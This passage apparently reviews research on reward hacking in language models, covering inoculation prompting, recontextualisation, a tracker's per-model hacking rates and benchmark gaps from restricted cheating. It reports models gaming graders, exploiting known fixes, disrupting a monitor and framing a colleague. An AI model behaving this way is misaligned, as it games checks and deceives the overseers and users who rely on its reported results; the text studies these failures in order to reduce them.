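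Reinforcement learning may cause less of this misalignment, because the model learns from its own answers. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers. Under the original instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Under similar or opposite instructions, it gave no misaligned answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Including the reasoning behind each answer also reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

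### Asking for hacks during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, asking for hacks also changes what the model samples. The push towards a hack with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)\Delta R$, so a prompt that raises $p$ from 0.0009 to 0.1 makes the initial push 100 times larger. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts with Olmo 7B, ranging from forbidding hacks to requesting them. The model learned to hack under all six, and soonest when the prompt requested hacks. Inoculation prompts also produced the highest rates of disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague. This is contrary to what MacDiarmid and colleagues had found, but Golechha and colleagues did only one run per prompt.

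The main objection to inoculation as a remedy for hacking is that the model still learns the hack and spends its training on it, though inoculation may limit what else the model learns from it. Once every rollout in a group hacks and earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from that group about solving the problem. Inoculation also had mixed results in the LeetCode and arithmetic experiments.

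*Recontextualisation* tries to avoid this cost by sampling answers under a prompt that discourages hacking and training on them under one that permits it. Let $p$ be the hack's probability under the first prompt and $p'$ its probability under the second. A hack then has an advantage of $(1-p)\Delta R$ and any other answer has $-p\,\Delta R$, so the expected push on the hack's logit under the second prompt is

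$$p(1-p)\Delta R\,(1-p')+(1-p)\,p\,\Delta R\,p'=p(1-p)\Delta R.$$

The second prompt's hack rate cancels out, so the push toward hacking stays as small as the discouraging prompt makes it. The model also ties part of what it learns to the permission to hack, which is absent when people use the model.

The earlier experiment, in which the model learned to hack even though every hack had been filtered out, did the opposite. It used more permissive prompts during sampling than during training. Recontextualisation has prevented several kinds of hack, but it relies on a prompt that actually discourages hacking. In a table in MIRI's report, the hacking rate is 80% under a task's original prompt and 95% after a request to use only methods that the designer probably intended.

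### How often released models hack

The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. It compares how models behave as autonomous agents, and one of its 17 tests measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

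| Model | Developer | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to depend on a few scenarios, but the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could. If every scenario counts equally, a model that always hacked one scenario and never hacked the other 24 would score 4%.

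A model's rate on one test does not establish how safe it is in general. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, with attacks succeeding 2.3% of the time. The hacking rates also apply only to Gray Swan's scenarios, and Hacker-Opus shows how much a visible grader can change a model's behaviour.

Another measure is how much a model's score falls when it has fewer chances to cheat. Cursor, which makes a code editor, compared its standard setup for software-repair benchmarks with a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, passed 91.2% of the tests in the standard setup and 82.0% in the stricter one. Newer models generally had larger gaps than older ones, although OpenAI's GPT models did not follow this trend. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the largest gap on one benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Cursor concluded that the standard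 score partly reflected access to known fixes.

Hacks also turn up in everyday work. The forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want* collected more than three thousand examples, some of which cost users thousands of dollars. We cannot convert this count of examples into a rate without knowing how many tasks the models completed in total.

### What developers say they changed

Developers report using several measures together against reward hacks. Anthropic says it puts significant effort into preventing and detecting hacks in its normal training, and it has used inoculation prompting in its reinforcement learning. One takeaway from the Hacker-Opus project is that developers will need to search their training environments for loopholes, monitor what models do during training, and use methods such as inoculation prompting to limit the harm from hacks they miss. MiMo-V2.6's developers also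 used more than one remedy.

These accounts do not show how much a penalty reduces hacking. If a developer repairs environments, adds a penalty and changes the prompts in the same training run, a low hacking rate could come from any of the three changes. Comparing models from different companies does not help either, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ in size, data and almost every other part of their training. To isolate the penalty's effect, a developer would have to train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, one with the penalty and one without, and test each copy with and without a visible grader.
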